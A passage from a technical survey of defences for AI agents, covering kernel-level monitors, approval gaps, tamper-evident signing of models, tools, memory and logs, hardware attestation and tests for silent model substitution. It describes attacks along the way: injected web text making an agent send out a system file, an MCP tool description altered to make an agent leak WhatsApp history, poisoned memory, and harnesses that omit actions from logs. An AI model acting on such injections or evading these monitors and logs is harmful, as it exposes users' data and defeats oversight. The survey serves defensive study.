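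ActPlane's result shows that the 13 paths in the table are an upper limit for the kernel position. Which of these paths a product checks depends on the hooks its developers have installed. Kernel controls can also be harder to deploy. ActPlane's programs loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

The simple gateway design produced the same counts with a second harness, OpenClaw, which suggests the results depend more on where the control sits than on the harness. But the counts for the 11 paths that the runs didn't use, including every path that depends on set-up, come from analysis alone. The researchers drew up the list of paths with help from AI models and did not prove it complete. Kernel records contain no message content and do not identify the tool call behind an event, so guardscope has to match events to actions using details such as the file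 or address involved.

The study did not test whether the controls made the right decisions. An action counts as checked even if a badly written policy allows it, and one refusal is weak evidence of how well ActPlane would stop real attacks.

Most products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the designs with narrower coverage. Gateways were the largest group, probably because a company can install one on its network without changing the computers that run its agents.

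### Linking kernel events to the agent's task

Several research systems try to add the missing purpose to kernel records. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, record both the agent's exchanges with its model and the kernel events on its computer. Encryption normally hides those exchanges, so AgentSight reads them on the agent's own computer, before encryption or after decryption. It then links the two records in three ways:

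- It follows the tree of programs that the agent started, including programs started by those programs.
- It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response.
- It matches file names, web addresses and commands in the response with those in the system calls.

AgentSight uses a second language model to read the combined record and look for actions that don't fit the task. In one staged attack, hidden text on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model recognised the attack. The researchers did not measure error rates. AgentSight only observes, so it could not have stopped the file from leaving. It added 0.4% to 4.9% to the running time of three coding tasks, with an average of 2.9%.

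These links can break if the agent leaves behind a file that an unrelated program opens hours later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving each exchange with the model a label that passes to the files and network connections the agent uses. A program that later opens a labelled file receives the label, so an investigator can trace the program's actions back to the original request.

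Labels can spread until they cover almost everything on the computer. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent request and recording a link to the old one. It traced delayed actions correctly in two staged cases, but its developers haven't measured how often it makes false links or misses real ones. AgentLoupe increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same tasks.

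*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks only programs and files. It can show that a program read a file the agent had written, but it is not designed to infer why the agent wrote it. The system added 0.2% to 3.5% to running time.

ActPlane establishes an action's purpose before the action runs instead of reconstructing it afterwards. Suppose a project's rules require the agent to run the tests before it commits a change (saves it to the project's history). The kernel has no information about which command runs the tests, but the agent can identify it by reading the project. The agent then writes a precise rule, and ActPlane enforces it in the kernel by tracking whether that command has succeeded since the last edit. Users and operators can load their own rules before the agent starts. The agent can add to these rules but cannot weaken them, even if an injection has taken it over.

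Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 samples of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. It detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three controls that check tool calls. The test favoured a kernel control such as ActPlane, because two-thirds of the violations happened inside a script or another file, where controls on tool calls detect little. All the systems performed about equally well on violations made directly through a tool call.

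ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 harmless samples, nearly always because a rule was too broad. The controls on tool calls wrongly interfered with 24 to 28. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of replayed agent work and 6.5% to that of compiling the Linux kernel, a much heavier job. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%.

ActPlane sends the agent a message explaining which rule it broke and how to comply. The agent complied after 98% of detections with this feedback, compared with 31% when it received only a refusal. A kernel control that only returns an error may therefore block one attempt without stopping the agent from trying another way to do the same thing.

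Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 software projects. ActPlane could enforce 45% of them by checking kernel events. It could not enforce the 38% that depended on what a file contained or the 17% that concerned matters such as reasoning or writing style.

*AgentKernel* proposes combining the two levels. A check first evaluates a tool call by its purpose and the origin of its data, then lists the system calls that the tool may make. The kernel starts enforcing the list before the tool runs. In the bank statement example, the check would determine whether the assistant should read the file at all, and the kernel would stop the tool from opening anything else.

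### Making every action pass the check

A check in the right place can still fail if the harness carries on with other work while waiting for an answer. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, five of which can ask a person to approve an action before it happens. In all five, the request for approval paused only the action that needed it. Another action the model had planned for the same step could go ahead during the pause, even if the person then refused approval.

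When Khan ran real models on unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It is probably less common in everyday use, because the models made one change at a time in more natural customer-service tasks. But an injection could make a model plan its actions in a way that exposes the gap.

Khan's remedy is a separate program, outside the framework, that must allow every action before it takes effect. It holds all of them while a person decides. In tests, it added about one millisecond per change. The guarantee covers only actions that go through this program. Khan used the kernel to force network traffic through it, but the developer has to separately route other channels, such as shared files, through it.

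The developer of an email assistant can get much of this protection by removing paths instead of monitoring them. If the assistant cannot run code, and only the monitor has the password for the mail account, the assistant can send mail from that account only through the monitor. A coding agent needs to run programs, so its developer has more reason to accept the overhead and noise of a kernel control.

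## Detecting changes to models, prompts, tools, memory and logs

Even if all of an email assistant's mail goes through a monitor, an intruder who can edit the monitor's list of approved contacts can still get private messages out. Tamper detection is a way to discover such an edit. It needs four parts:

- **A reference** that records the approved state. For the contacts file, this could be the file's hash at the moment the user last approved it.
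- **A fresh measurement** of the current state, which here means hashing the file again.
- **A comparison** between the two.
- **A verifier that the attacker does not control.** An intruder who can change the checking program or the reference can make any file pass.

If the developer takes the reference measurement after an attacker has altered the file, the altered file becomes the approved version. Even with a sound reference, the harness will miss later edits if it measures the file only at startup.

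Tamper resistance, tamper evidence and safety are different properties. A tamper-resistant file is hard to change, for example because it is on read-only storage. If a tamper-evident file is changed, anyone who runs the check can find out. A safe file does no harm when the assistant uses it. A contacts file that contained a fraudster's address from the start could be both tamper-resistant and tamper-evident, but it would not be safe. Developers sometimes confuse these terms. A signature makes a model tamper-evident, because it lets the recipient detect a change but does not prevent one. Yet Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announces a tool for signing models, says that signatures make models "tamper resistant".

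### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Changing any of them can change the model's behaviour, so a publisher has to protect them together.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its format. The publisher hashes every file and writes a manifest, which is a list pairing each file's path with its hash (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key and puts the signature in a separate file, so the model files don't change.

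The recipient uses the matching public key to check the signature on the manifest, then hashes the model files again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. An intruder who alters the weights would also have to alter their hash in the manifest, which would invalidate the signature. The recipient should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, because otherwise an intruder could add one.

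The recipient also has to check who signed. Anyone can create a key and make a valid signature, so Sigstore's tool has users specify the identity they expect. Publishers can sign with a company certificate, a plain key pair, or Sigstore's "keyless" method, in which the signer logs in to an existing account and the software creates a temporary key.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the model-signing software in April 2025, and OpenSSF published the OMS format in June. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

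A valid signature shows that the files are the ones a particular publisher signed. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that signing model files doesn't cover the training data or the model's outputs. A company that uses a model over the internet has no model files to hash, so it needs a different kind of proof, which the next section covers.

Checking a signature only at download also leaves the files unprotected afterwards. *Runtime conventional security threats*, a guide from the non-profit security foundation OWASP, recommends access controls, checksums and encryption for stored weights. A developer can also have the server verify the files each time it loads the model.

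### Checking one piece of a large file

When a company splits a large weights file across several machines, a Merkle tree lets each machine check only its own piece. It does this by combining hashes in pairs. With a single hash for the whole file, every machine would need all the data.

Take a file in eight pieces, *p*₁ to *p*₈. The publisher hashes each piece, then hashes the results two at a time until one hash is left:

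*a*ᵢ = H(*p*ᵢ) for each of the eight pieces

*b*₁ = H(*a*₁, *a*₂), *b*₂ = H(*a*₃, *a*₄), *b*₃ = H(*a*₅, *a*₆), *b*₄ = H(*a*₇, *a*₈)

*c*₁ = H(*b*₁, *b*₂), *c*₂ = H(*b*₃, *b*₄)

root = H(*c*₁, *c*₂)

The publisher signs the root. If someone changes the third piece, *a*₃ changes, and so do *b*₂, *c*₁ and the root. A change to any other piece also changes the root.

A machine that holds only *p*₃ needs the hashes *a*₄, *b*₁ and *c*₂ to check it. These are called sibling hashes because each is the other half of a pair on the path to the root. The machine computes *a*₃ from its piece, then combines *a*₃ with *a*₄ to get *b*₂, *b*₂ with *b*₁ to get *c*₁, and *c*₁ with *c*₂ to get a root. If this matches the signed root, the piece is intact. The sibling hashes can come from an untrusted source, because false ones would produce a different root.

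Checking one of *n* pieces takes log₂ *n* sibling hashes, rounded up. If a file of about 16 gigabytes is split into 16,384 pieces, each piece needs 14 sibling hashes, or 448 bytes if each hash has 32 bytes. A list of all the hashes would take up half a megabyte. The check covers only that piece, so another part of the file could still be corrupt.

### Prompts and settings

The same method works for the text and settings that control an agent. A system prompt often contains details that change with each request, such as the date or the user's name, so a developer should hash the template before the harness fills them in. Settings need protection as much as code does, because raising a scanner's threshold from 0.7 to 1 could disable the scanner without changing its code.

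Harmless differences can also change a hash. Two settings files may contain the same values in a different order, so the program should convert each file to a fixed format before hashing it.

The contacts file is harder to protect because the user keeps editing it. After each edit, the application can ask the user to confirm the change and then sign the new version. The assistant must not be able to use the signing key. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make it add an address and sign the new version without the user's confirmation.

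### A tool that changed after approval

Tool descriptions need repeated checks because an outside server can change them at any time. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the danger with an agent connected to two MCP servers, a trusted one for sending and reading WhatsApp messages and another that belonged to the attacker.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker's server first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day, which the user approved. The second time the server started, it kept the tool's name but changed its description to include hidden instructions about how to use the WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker through the trusted WhatsApp server. The agent only had to read the new description for the attack to work, and never had to call the attacker's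 tool.

Some programs that connected agents to tools showed users a tool's description at installation but did not notify them when it changed. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, explains that these programs typically approve a tool by its name or for a session, and don't check the full definition again before each use. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) traces the problem to the protocol itself, which ties the user's consent to a tool's name rather than its definition.

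The remedy is pinning. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) recommends fixing the version of a server and its tools and checking a hash of each tool's description before the tool runs. When the user approves a tool, the harness stores a hash of its complete definition, including its description and the inputs it accepts. Each time the server sends the definition, the harness hashes it again. If the hash has changed, the harness withholds the new definition from the model and asks the user to approve it. In the WhatsApp demonstration, pinning would have exposed the change at the second launch.

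The pin should also record which server supplied the tool. Otherwise a malicious server could offer a tool with the same name as a trusted one, and the agent might send it a sensitive request.

Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* describes a working version of pinning. The security company's tool uses "trust on first use": it accepts the first definition it receives as the reference, then requires manual approval for any update. If the first definition is malicious, the tool will keep it as the reference. The approval screen therefore has to display everything the model will read. Invariant Labs found that many programs showed users only a simplified version, so users could approve instructions they had never seen.

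Pinning a tool's description also does not pin the code behind it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes servers that add a backdoor without changing their tool interface, and servers that start using malicious versions of their dependencies. Developers can also hash the code of a tool that runs on their own computer, but if the tool runs on someone else's server, the harness can only check what the server sends.

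### Memory is supposed to change

An assistant's memory is harder to protect because a new entry may be one the user wants. If an intruder adds a false note directly to the memory file, a hash or signature can expose the change because the note bypassed the assistant's normal procedure for saving memories. But if a stranger sends an email falsely saying that a supplier has a new bank account, the assistant may save the account number through that normal procedure. The harness then updates the hash as it does for any new entry, so the false note passes every later integrity check.

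Rahman and Kim (2026) likewise argue in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* that a signature on a memory entry proves that an authorised component wrote it, but not that the entry is true. If an attacker takes over a plugin that is allowed to write to memory, any false entries it writes will carry valid signatures.

Poisoned memory entries can also be hard to recognise by reading them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes that they often look like valid facts, policies or past experiences and contain no explicit command. They may do nothing until much later. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), agents retrieve memories by their similarity to the current task, without checking how far to trust them. One false entry can affect many people. In an example from OWASP, a customer invents a returns policy in a support request, an agent saves a summary in a shared memory, and other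 agents repeat the policy to other customers.

### Recording where a memory came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what happened to it. OWASP recommends recording each memory entry's source, the agent or session that wrote it, the time, and the section of memory it belongs to. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system for agents, also stores the writer's trust score at the time and a history of every modification.

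In the bank account example, a provenance label records that the number came from a stranger's email, so the harness can require confirmation before using it for anything important. The label doesn't show whether the number is correct.

The label has to survive when the assistant rewrites the information. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious web page and summarises it in its own words. The resulting note looks like the agent's own harmless memory, and weeks later it leads the agent to send out a customer list. Louck's system prevents this by giving each note the lowest trust level among its sources:

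trust(note) = min(trust(source 1), …, trust(source *n*))

The system assigns the original labels based on the channel through which data arrives, such as the user's own input, an approved tool or an outside web page, and never infers them from the text. If untrusted data would determine an important detail of an action, such as who receives a payment, the system blocks the action unless two independent trusted sources confirm that detail (multiple copies of the same web page do not count) or the user approves that exact action.

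This would matter if the user asked the email assistant to send the supplier's bank details to the accounts department. The department is on the list of approved contacts, so a check on recipients alone would let the false number through. Louck's rule would hold the message until someone confirmed the number.

Louck used a program to explore all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions. Untrusted data did not cause an important action without the required confirmation in any of these states. A further argument extends the result to larger memories, although a computer has checked only part of that argument. The guarantee assumes that the original labels are correct, but if an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's output will still be labeled as trusted.

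In Louck's tests on eight models, attacks that disguised the origin of data succeeded up to 68% of the time against other kinds of defence but never against Louck's. Louck designed both the tests and the defence, so an independent attacker might do better. A false memory can also still influence an ordinary answer, because the system's strict rule applies only to consequential actions.

Some systems instead estimate how trustworthy an entry is from its content. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that attackers can exploit this by writing in a confident tone. It proposes a limit based on the source:

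trust = min(trust from provenance, trust from content)

Suspicious wording can then lower an entry's trust, but convincing wording can't raise it above the level its source deserves.

Rahman and Kim use a separate record to check one type of memory, a note that the agent has already completed a safety step. Only the trusted code that carries out actions can write to this record. The agent may skip the step only if the record shows that the step was completed. The check protects only the steps that a developer has connected to the record.

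Provenance also helps with cleaning up. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, describes a test in which researchers added 30 harmful entries to a memory and tried seven ways of removing them. They scored each method by

recovery = harmonic mean(share of harmful entries removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the harm returning

Deleting everything would score zero because no useful memory would remain. The best method, which removed entries from untrusted sources, scored 0.64. When a true entry from a trusted source also contained harmful instructions, no automatic method could remove them without losing the true information, so the system sets such entries aside for a person to review. OWASP acknowledges that telling legitimate updates from poisoning remains difficult at scale, and advises limiting which agents can write to each part of memory so that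 a mistake affects less of it.

### What an agent's log should contain

After an incident, investigators need to know what the agent read, what it did and who allowed it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing agents' behaviour, list the material that such a record can include. It covers:

- the user's request, the system prompt and the policies in force
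- searches and the documents they returned
- tool calls, with their inputs, results and errors
- every time the agent read from or wrote to memory
- messages between agents
- changes the agent made to other systems, and its final answer

When an agent retrieves a memory, Wang and colleagues also want the log to record what prompted the retrieval, where the memory originally came from, and which later actions it influenced. If the memory turns out to be false, investigators can then find everything that depended on it.

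The survey distinguishes between facts that the harness records directly, links that someone infers later, and explanations that the agent gives. A harness can record that the assistant read Bob's email and then wrote to a supplier, but not that the email caused the message. The assistant may give the email as its reason, but that is only a claim about its own behaviour. Investigators could test the claim by running the task again without the email, though the result may vary from run to run.

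*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) puts similar information into fixed fields, including the version of the policy that a monitor applied, who approved the action, and hashes of the agent's code and tools. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy. Fixed fields make logs easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for the monitor's decision returned 79 matches, of which only one was relevant. A search by field returned only that one.

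### Chaining the entries together

A log is useful as evidence only if nobody can quietly rewrite it. A hash chain links each entry to the ones before it:

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i* − 1), entry *i*)

The chain begins with a fixed value, *h*(0). Suppose the assistant's log has five entries, and the third records that the assistant sent a bank statement to an outside address. An intruder changes the address. The stored value of *h*(3) no longer matches the entry, so the intruder replaces it. Now *h*(4) is wrong, because the harness calculated it from the old *h*(3).

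An intruder with full access to the log can also recalculate *h*(4) and *h*(5), which makes the altered chain consistent. Detecting this requires someone else to hold the original *h*(5), which will not match the new one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that prevents changes. The copy also reveals when someone has deleted entries from the end of the log, since the shorter chain would otherwise look complete.

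Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these limits by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated events. The chain alone exposed the changes at nine positions but missed them at the final entry, because there was no later entry to check it against. Adding a Merkle tree for each group of 100 events exposed the changes there too, provided that the intruder could not also replace the stored root.

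The tests also included forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log that agree up to some point and then differ. The operator could give one version to a customer and the other to an auditor, and each would pass its own checks. Only comparison with an outside copy of the roots exposed the forks, and it did so in all ten tests.

Recording an event with the full system took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls, for their outside copy. Storing the root for each group of 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

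Two companies can use an outside timestamping service instead of a blockchain if they agree on one in advance. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if the agent's operator also runs the log and tamper evidence is the only safeguard, everyone else still has to trust the operator.

The outside copy protects only entries recorded before the last copy. At one event per second and 100 events per group, an intruder could rewrite up to about 100 seconds of history. An intruder who takes over the computer can also write false entries from then on, and the chain will include them like any others.

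Long-lasting logs can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, each entry in the chain contains a hash of the sensitive content, and the encrypted content is stored separately, so an operator can erase it without breaking the chain. Investigators can still confirm afterwards that a decision was made and what the outcome was, but they can no longer read the message.

Few agent developers seem to use any of these methods. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or tamper evidence in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed.

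### Events that nobody recorded

A hash chain protects entries after the harness has written them, so it cannot reveal an event that the harness never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it sends the same two emails and a third without approval, which it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes, their signatures and any outside copies of the latest hash. An auditor who has only the log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, and so can never safely confirm that a person approved every email.

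In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log kept by a coding agent's harness. They then altered the harness so that it left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The chain still passed its integrity check in all 28 runs.

Ordinary software can create similar gaps without any attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, the harness rejects them and prompts the model again, but records neither the calls nor the rejection. This and one other problem left calls missing from the logs of 19 of the 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

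Changes to a harness's log can be detected by comparing it with a second record that the harness does not write. Dai and colleagues kept such a record of the programs the harness started and the messages it exchanged with the model. They compared the two records to find events missing from the harness's log and events that appeared only there, which were probably invented. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. With only 84 unaltered logs, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. Language models that read only the harness's log did much worse. The best balanced of them flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones.

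For an email assistant, the mail server can provide the second record, as long as the assistant doesn't control it. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which the assistant's signed log passes every check but contains three external emails with attachments, while the mail server recorded four. The missing email proves that something is wrong, but not what. The assistant may have sent it without logging it, someone may have removed the entry before the harness signed the log, or a person may have used the same account. To settle the question, the mail server would have to record which program sent each message.

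A second record has the same coverage problem as a monitor, because it includes only the actions that pass through the system keeping it. A mail server, for example, has no record of a file that the assistant uploaded to a website.

### A signed backdoor, an update and a stolen key

Suppose a publisher unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data, and the model learns a backdoor. The publisher signs the files, and the developer of the email assistant downloads them. The signature is valid and every hash matches, because nobody has changed the files since they were signed. Tamper detection has worked correctly, but the model is still dangerous. The developer would need the scanning methods described earlier to have a chance of finding the backdoor. Once someone finds it, the signature identifies the publisher and lets other users check whether they have the same files.

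Legitimate updates also raise alarms. When the publisher releases a new version, every changed file has a new hash, so a harness that has pinned the old version raises an alarm even though nothing is wrong. A developer can avoid this by accepting any version with the publisher's signature, but then loses the chance to review updates first. The harness should then also check the version number, because an older version with a known fault still has a valid signature, and an intruder could put it back.

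If a thief steals the publisher's signing key, they can alter the model and give it a signature that passes verification. Users who pinned the genuine version's hash can still detect the change, but new users have no earlier hash to compare. A public record of signatures gives the publisher the best chance of noticing. According to *model transparency*, the documentation for the OpenSSF signing tool, Sigstore records each signing event in a public log that only allows additions. A publisher who watches this log can notice a signature they did not make. But the tool also accepts ordinary keys without Sigstore, and a thief who signs with one of those leaves no entry in the log.

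Once the publisher discovers the theft, they can withdraw the key and tell users to reject new signatures made with it. Users then need to know which older signatures are genuine. A timestamp from an independent service can prove that a signature existed before the theft, whereas the thief could have chosen the date inside the signature file. Users can keep the models whose independent timestamps predate the theft and replace the rest.

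## Checking which model and code are running on someone else's computer

If an email assistant uses a model on another company's servers, the assistant's developer receives only the model's answers and has no model files to check against a signature. The company could replace or alter the model, and the developer might never find out.

A provider may save money by quantizing a model, which compresses it by storing each weight with fewer bits, or by passing some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements that found silent downgrades and switches between models at gateways, which resell access to many companies' models.

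Other changes are mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped its servers from choosing the most likely tokens. Nobody noticed for weeks, although the bug put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts. The paper also cites a test of companies that offered the open model Kimi K2. On a rough measure of how the model called tools, some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference copy.

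### What the US government requires of vendors

The US government has the same problem with AI systems that it buys for defence and intelligence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) covers systems that US forces depend on. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to block, degrade or "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

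The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems.

The memorandum does not specify a technical check for unapproved changes. A contract lets the government punish a vendor for such a change, but only after someone discovers it. The requirement also concerns what vendors are able to do, and a vendor that runs a model on its own servers can alter it whatever the contract says. An agency could avoid this by running the model on government computers and checking the files itself. Otherwise, it needs evidence from the vendor's hardware or from tests of the model's answers.

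### How attestation works

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software a computer has loaded. Providers usually combine it with a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts to keep out even the computer's owner. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines in this way. Attestation has five steps:

1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
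2. As the protected machine starts, it hashes each program before running it and chains the hashes together, as in a tamper-evident log, to produce a single measurement that depends on all of them.
3. The customer's device sends a fresh random number. The processor returns a signed report with the measurement, the random number, the version of its own built-in software, and a public key created inside the protected machine.
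4. The device checks the signature, the certificate, the version and the random number. It then compares the measurement with the value that the software's publisher has made public.
5. If everything matches, the device encrypts its data with the public key from the report and sends it.

The random number stops a provider from saving a genuine report, changing the software and then sending the old report. The public key is meant to ensure that only the measured software can read the data.

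Attestation identifies the model only if the measurement covers the weights. If a provider measures just the program that runs the model, it can swap in a smaller model and get the same measurement. One remedy is for the measured program to hash the weights as it loads them and stop unless the hash matches a value in its own code.

The version number shows whether a machine has a chip maker's fix for a fault. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an administrator of the host computer interfere with a protected machine. For each type of processor, AMD lists the lowest version that includes the fix, so customers can refuse to send data to a machine that reports a lower one.

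An AI server usually needs two reports, because the model runs mainly on a graphics processor (GPU) with its own protected environment. Intel and NVIDIA offer a service that lets customers verify both.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. The servers must not keep a user's data after answering, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out special access for company staff, even during a serious outage. An attacker should also be unable to single out one user's data.

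Apple enters each release of its server software in a public log, from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can read it. If Apple secretly gave a server a version that copied requests, devices would refuse to use that server. Apple could get around this by adding the version to the log, but then outside researchers could find and inspect it.

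In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions for hardware Apple doesn't own. Apple keeps a permanent record of every machine in the system, which makes it harder for someone to add a compromised one unnoticed. For components that could leak user data, attestation also relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a fault in one vendor's product should not be enough to make a device accept a false attestation. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

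### How much confidential mode slows a model

Confidential mode, NVIDIA's name for the protected environment on its GPUs, slows a model partly because data moving to and from the GPU needs encryption and extra copying. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured 4% to 8% less output per second on NVIDIA's H100. The loss shrank when the GPU handled more requests at once or longer inputs, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that a larger model can reach its capacity limit at fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, so a provider may need spare machines for busy periods.

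Software settings can affect performance more than the hardware does. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the two modes on a single machine with B200 GPUs. Confidential mode reduced output by 1% to 3% when they configured the software well, but by 30% to 40% with standard settings. A provider with 100 fully used GPUs would need about two more to offset a 2% loss, and 54 more to offset a 35% loss. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in showing that the loss can be small.

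### Comparing answers with a reference copy

If a provider doesn't offer attestation, a customer can test the model's answers. A single answer proves little because models generate text partly at random, so the customer sends the same prompts many times to both the provider and a trusted copy of the model. The customer then checks whether the two sets of answers follow the same distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. Let *P* be the distribution of the reference copy's answers to a prompt and *Q* the distribution of the provider's. The test starts from the hypothesis that *P* = *Q* and measures the distance between them:

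*D* = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2 · E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the reference copy, *q* and *q*′ are two from the provider, and E means the average over many pairs. The function *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character.

For example, if two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, two of the provider's answers match at 24, and a reference answer and a provider's answer match at 18, then *D* = 20 + 24 − 2 · 18 = 8. If the models were identical, all three averages would be about the same and *D* would be close to zero.

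To find out whether a *D* of 8 could be due to chance, the customer pools the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates *D* again. The customer repeats this many times and rejects the hypothesis if fewer than 5% of the splits give a *D* of 8 or more. This keeps the false positive rate at about 5%.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. It was much weaker at detecting milder compression, such as a 16-bit version of a 32-bit original. It always detected a switch to a different model, except between some members of the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

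In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models. They flagged 11, and each test cost less than $1. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the answers from one differed from the genuine Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Liang co-founded that company, but the researchers say they shared no results with any provider before publication. The services may have changed since 2024, and an endpoint that failed did not necessarily perform worse.

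### Honest settings and partial substitution

A difference in answers doesn't prove that a provider has changed the model. Providers also choose the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and may add a repetition penalty or a default system prompt. *CertClaim* (2026) argues that existing tests compare a service with only one reference set-up, so an honest change of settings looks like substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports this problem with its own test. With five prompts and 250 requests, the test detects complete replacement of the model at a high rate, but it can also reject an unchanged model because of its settings.

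A provider can make detection harder by replacing only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that looks for individual answers the claimed model would be unlikely to write. It gives each answer a score:

*z* = Σ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ *σ*ₜ²)

where *s*ₜ measures how surprising token *t* is to the claimed model, *H*ₜ is the surprise expected at that point, and *σ*ₜ² is its variance. Honest settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the tester first finds the temperature at which the scores balance out around zero. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

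In trials with 200 requests, the test flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. The researchers also adapted the 2024 test and the *Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each of the provider's answers against about 100 reference answers, to allow for the same honest settings. Neither adapted test detected any of the 10% substitutions.

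Even a false positive rate of 6.9% is high for routine use. A customer who tested that endpoint every day would wrongly suspect it about 25 times a year. In one combination, the new test also failed to detect an older version of the same model at 10% substitution, and doubling the requests to 400 didn't help.

This method needs the claimed model's weights, which customers don't have for closed models. They can instead compare a gateway's answers with those from the developer's own service, or compare today's answers with last month's. The second comparison can reveal a change but can't show that the model was genuine to begin with. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for signs of substitution in the reasoning summaries that some services show to users. *AgentProv* (2026) tests which of several equivalent tools an agent chooses,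 which would suit an email assistant. However, *CertClaim* points out that a new system prompt could also change those choices.

### Recomputing the provider's answer

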